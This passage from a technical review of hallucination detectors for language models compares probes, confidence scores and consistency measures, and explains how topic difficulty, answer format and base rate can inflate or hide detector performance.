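These results suggest that, on questions unlike its training data, a trained confidence estimate may mainly capture what a consistency score measures without labels. It would still take less computation, but it would miss wrong answers that the model repeats, as would a probe trained to predict semantic entropy.

The study doesn't show whether training adds anything beyond consistency, because it doesn't report how well consistency alone predicts accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the two published correlations imply only that the correlation between consistency and accuracy is between 0.56 and 0.96. The trained confidence has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, so consistency alone could be a much worse predictor or a better one.

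The result applies most directly to hidden-state probes that score a question before the generator answers it. Kossen and colleagues predicted semantic entropy from the activations such probes use, showing that these activations carry information about the generator's uncertainty. However, Yax and colleagues also trained adapters inside the generator, which ordinary probes leave unchanged.

When the subject is new, a BERT that reads only the question and one answer can't use consistency, so it must rely on its limited knowledge and whatever it learned about the wording of questions and answers. HalluCounter's BERT also receives agreement ratings, which may be why training on Kaggle questions hurt its performance on *Jeopardy!* clues only slightly. Chauhan and colleagues' score-based classifiers also transferred well between related question sets.

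### A probe trained on the model's own judgement

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, tested how well a probe trained without truth labels transfers. Their method, IRIS, has Llama-3.1-8B reason about whether a statement is true and records the activations at the end of its reasoning. The model also outputs a probability that the statement is correct. A small neural network learns to predict that probability from the activations.

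The researchers trained IRIS on each of six topics or sources from three datasets and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy averaged 72.5% when the training and test statements came from the same source and 69.4% when they didn't. Asking Llama directly whether the statements were true gave an average of 69.4% on the same six sources, or 70.3% with step-by-step reasoning, although these figures apparently cover all the statements and not just the fifth used for testing. On new sources, IRIS was therefore about as accurate as asking Llama, the model it learned from.

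The next table gives average accuracy on the three full datasets. True-False contains short factual statements, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Probe | Labels used in training | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Truth labels, same source | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| IRIS | Llama's stated confidence, same source | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
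| MIND | Automatic labels, Wikipedia continuations | 52.4% | 50.7% | 54.1% |

MIND labels its own training data by checking whether the names in a model's continuation match those in the original article. Its accuracy was about 70% on held-out data of that kind but close to 50% on the three datasets. The original method uses the activations of the model that wrote the text, but Srey and colleagues used Llama's, which may have contributed to the drop.

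The researchers always trained and tested SAPLMA, the supervised probe, on the same source, so these experiments don't measure how well it transfers. SAPLMA beat IRIS on HaluEval2 and HELM, which shows that truth labels can help on familiar data, but not whether SAPLMA would keep its lead on new questions.

### How topic difficulty can look like detection

If some topics are harder than others, a detector can raise its AUC by recognizing the topic, without judging the answers. Differences between datasets could have the same effect in *HalluScan*. Suppose a test set has 500 history answers, 80% of them hallucinated, and 500 geography answers, 20% of them hallucinated. A detector that flags every history answer and no geography answers catches 400 of the 500 hallucinations and passes 400 of the 500 correct answers. Its AUC and balanced accuracy are both 0.80, but its AUC within either topic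 is 0.50. On a new set with the two hallucination rates reversed, its AUC is 0.20.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found the same problem with task types in RAGTruth. For Llama-2-7B, the test set has 150 responses from each of three tasks. Hallucinations occur in 123 of the texts written from structured data, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. A rule that flags every text written from data, and nothing else, catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and passes 88% of the correct ones, for an AUC of 0.71.

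The table compares this rule with detectors trained on the generator's activations. All values are AUCs, and the last column shows how the RAGTruth detectors perform on SQuAD.

| Detector | All RAGTruth tasks | Single RAGTruth tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag texts written from data | 0.71 | 0.50 | Not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.55 |
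| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.50 |

All three trained detectors do worse on each task separately than on the pooled answers. They could easily have learned the task types, because another logistic regression identified the structured-data prompts from the activations with an AUC of 1.0. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probe scored 0.842 on this model's answers to the same three tasks, so 0.71 is a fairer baseline for that score than 0.50.

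The supervised probes perform close to chance on SQuAD. If they had learned to track the generator's uncertainty, as Yax and colleagues' models did, they would probably have kept some of that ability. But the two tests differ in many ways, and the SQuAD comparison includes no consistency score to show how much uncertainty there was to detect.

A control that reads only the question can measure this shortcut. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Its input was the question as represented by Sentence-BERT, a small text encoder, so it received nothing from Llama except the training labels. They compared the classifier with a hidden-state probe and two confidence scores on ParaRel, a set of factual questions grouped by type, such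 as a person's field of work.

| AUC on ParaRel | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence in the first token | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| Confidence in the first token of a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

On familiar topics, the probe beats the question-only classifier by 0.06, although it uses the activations of the model whose answers it predicts. On new topics, it falls below the one-word confidence score, which uses labels only to choose settings such as how many token probabilities to average. The probe also falls below that score with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.687 against 0.745). Ordinary first-token confidence drops on new topics too, so a simple score isn't necessarily robust.

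Some of this apparent difficulty comes from bad labels. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. A researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and measures how often the detector gives the wrong answer the higher hallucination score. A detector that has learned only which questions are hard gives both answers the same score, so its result is exactly 0.50. In the history and geography example, the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

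The test doesn't suit every method. Semantic entropy also gives both answers the same score, although it measures real uncertainty. The test also leaves out questions that the generator always gets wrong, where a trained detector could be most valuable.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran a test of this kind on logic puzzles. The generator was a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Kirin used only answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point. Across questions, the probe's AUC was 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence.

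The probe had learned more than question difficulty. On 1,164 further questions, it predicted correctness about as well as token confidence combined with simple features of the question, which alone would suggest that it mostly recognised hard puzzles. But when one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one as more likely to be correct in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval roughly 63% to 83%, if the pairs are independent).

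A language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text. The paired test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the generator. Once several complete answers were available, using the probe along with their agreement was not measurably better than using agreement alone for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

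### Subject matter, answer format and base rate

Two question sets usually differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from a lower score on the second one what the detector failed to learn. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed some of these factors separately. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions from MedQA with its correct answer and one wrong option. They then ran the pairs through four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained a logistic regression on the models' activations to separate right answers from wrong ones.

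| What changed after training | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Writing style | −0.10 |
| Exam: medical questions from MMLU | −0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | −0.21 |

Every test set contains one right and one wrong answer per question, so the base rate is always 50% and knowing which questions are hard doesn't help. This may be why the probe loses only 0.03 on a new specialty, while Seo and colleagues' probe loses 0.18 on new topics in ParaRel. A change of subject alone may do little harm to a detector that couldn't learn topic difficulty in training. However, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the models didn't write the answers themselves, so the small loss may not hold for generated answers.

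The largest loss came from switching between two medical exams. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient cases like those in MedQA and concluded that the question format didn't explain the loss. The exams also differ in how their writers invent wrong options, and a probe could have learned to recognise MedQA's wrong options.

Answer format can matter more when the generator writes or chooses its own answers, because the format changes how often a guess succeeds. In Yax and colleagues' study, the models' average accuracy fell from 51.5% with four options to 34.6% with ten on nearly the same MMLU-Pro test questions. Formats can also differ within one dataset, such as Mintaka, where Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions but only 40% of those asking for a number. On HotpotQA, removing questions with only two possible answers lowered the AUC of Seo and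 colleagues' probe from 0.81 to 0.73.

A change in the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, affects which threshold works best but not the AUC. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a SAPLMA probe on RAGTruth, where half the test answers were hallucinated. On SQuAD, where the rate was 26%, the probe flagged every answer as hallucinated. Its AUC there was 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so a better threshold would have helped only slightly.

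Plain accuracy hides the problem when one class dominates. SAPLMA, IRIS and a third probe each classify 55 of 59 statements correctly (93.22%) on one part of HaluEval2. Probes that gave every statement the more common label would also get identical results. To isolate the effect of the base rate, a researcher can randomly remove answers from the larger class until the old and new test sets have the same share of hallucinations.
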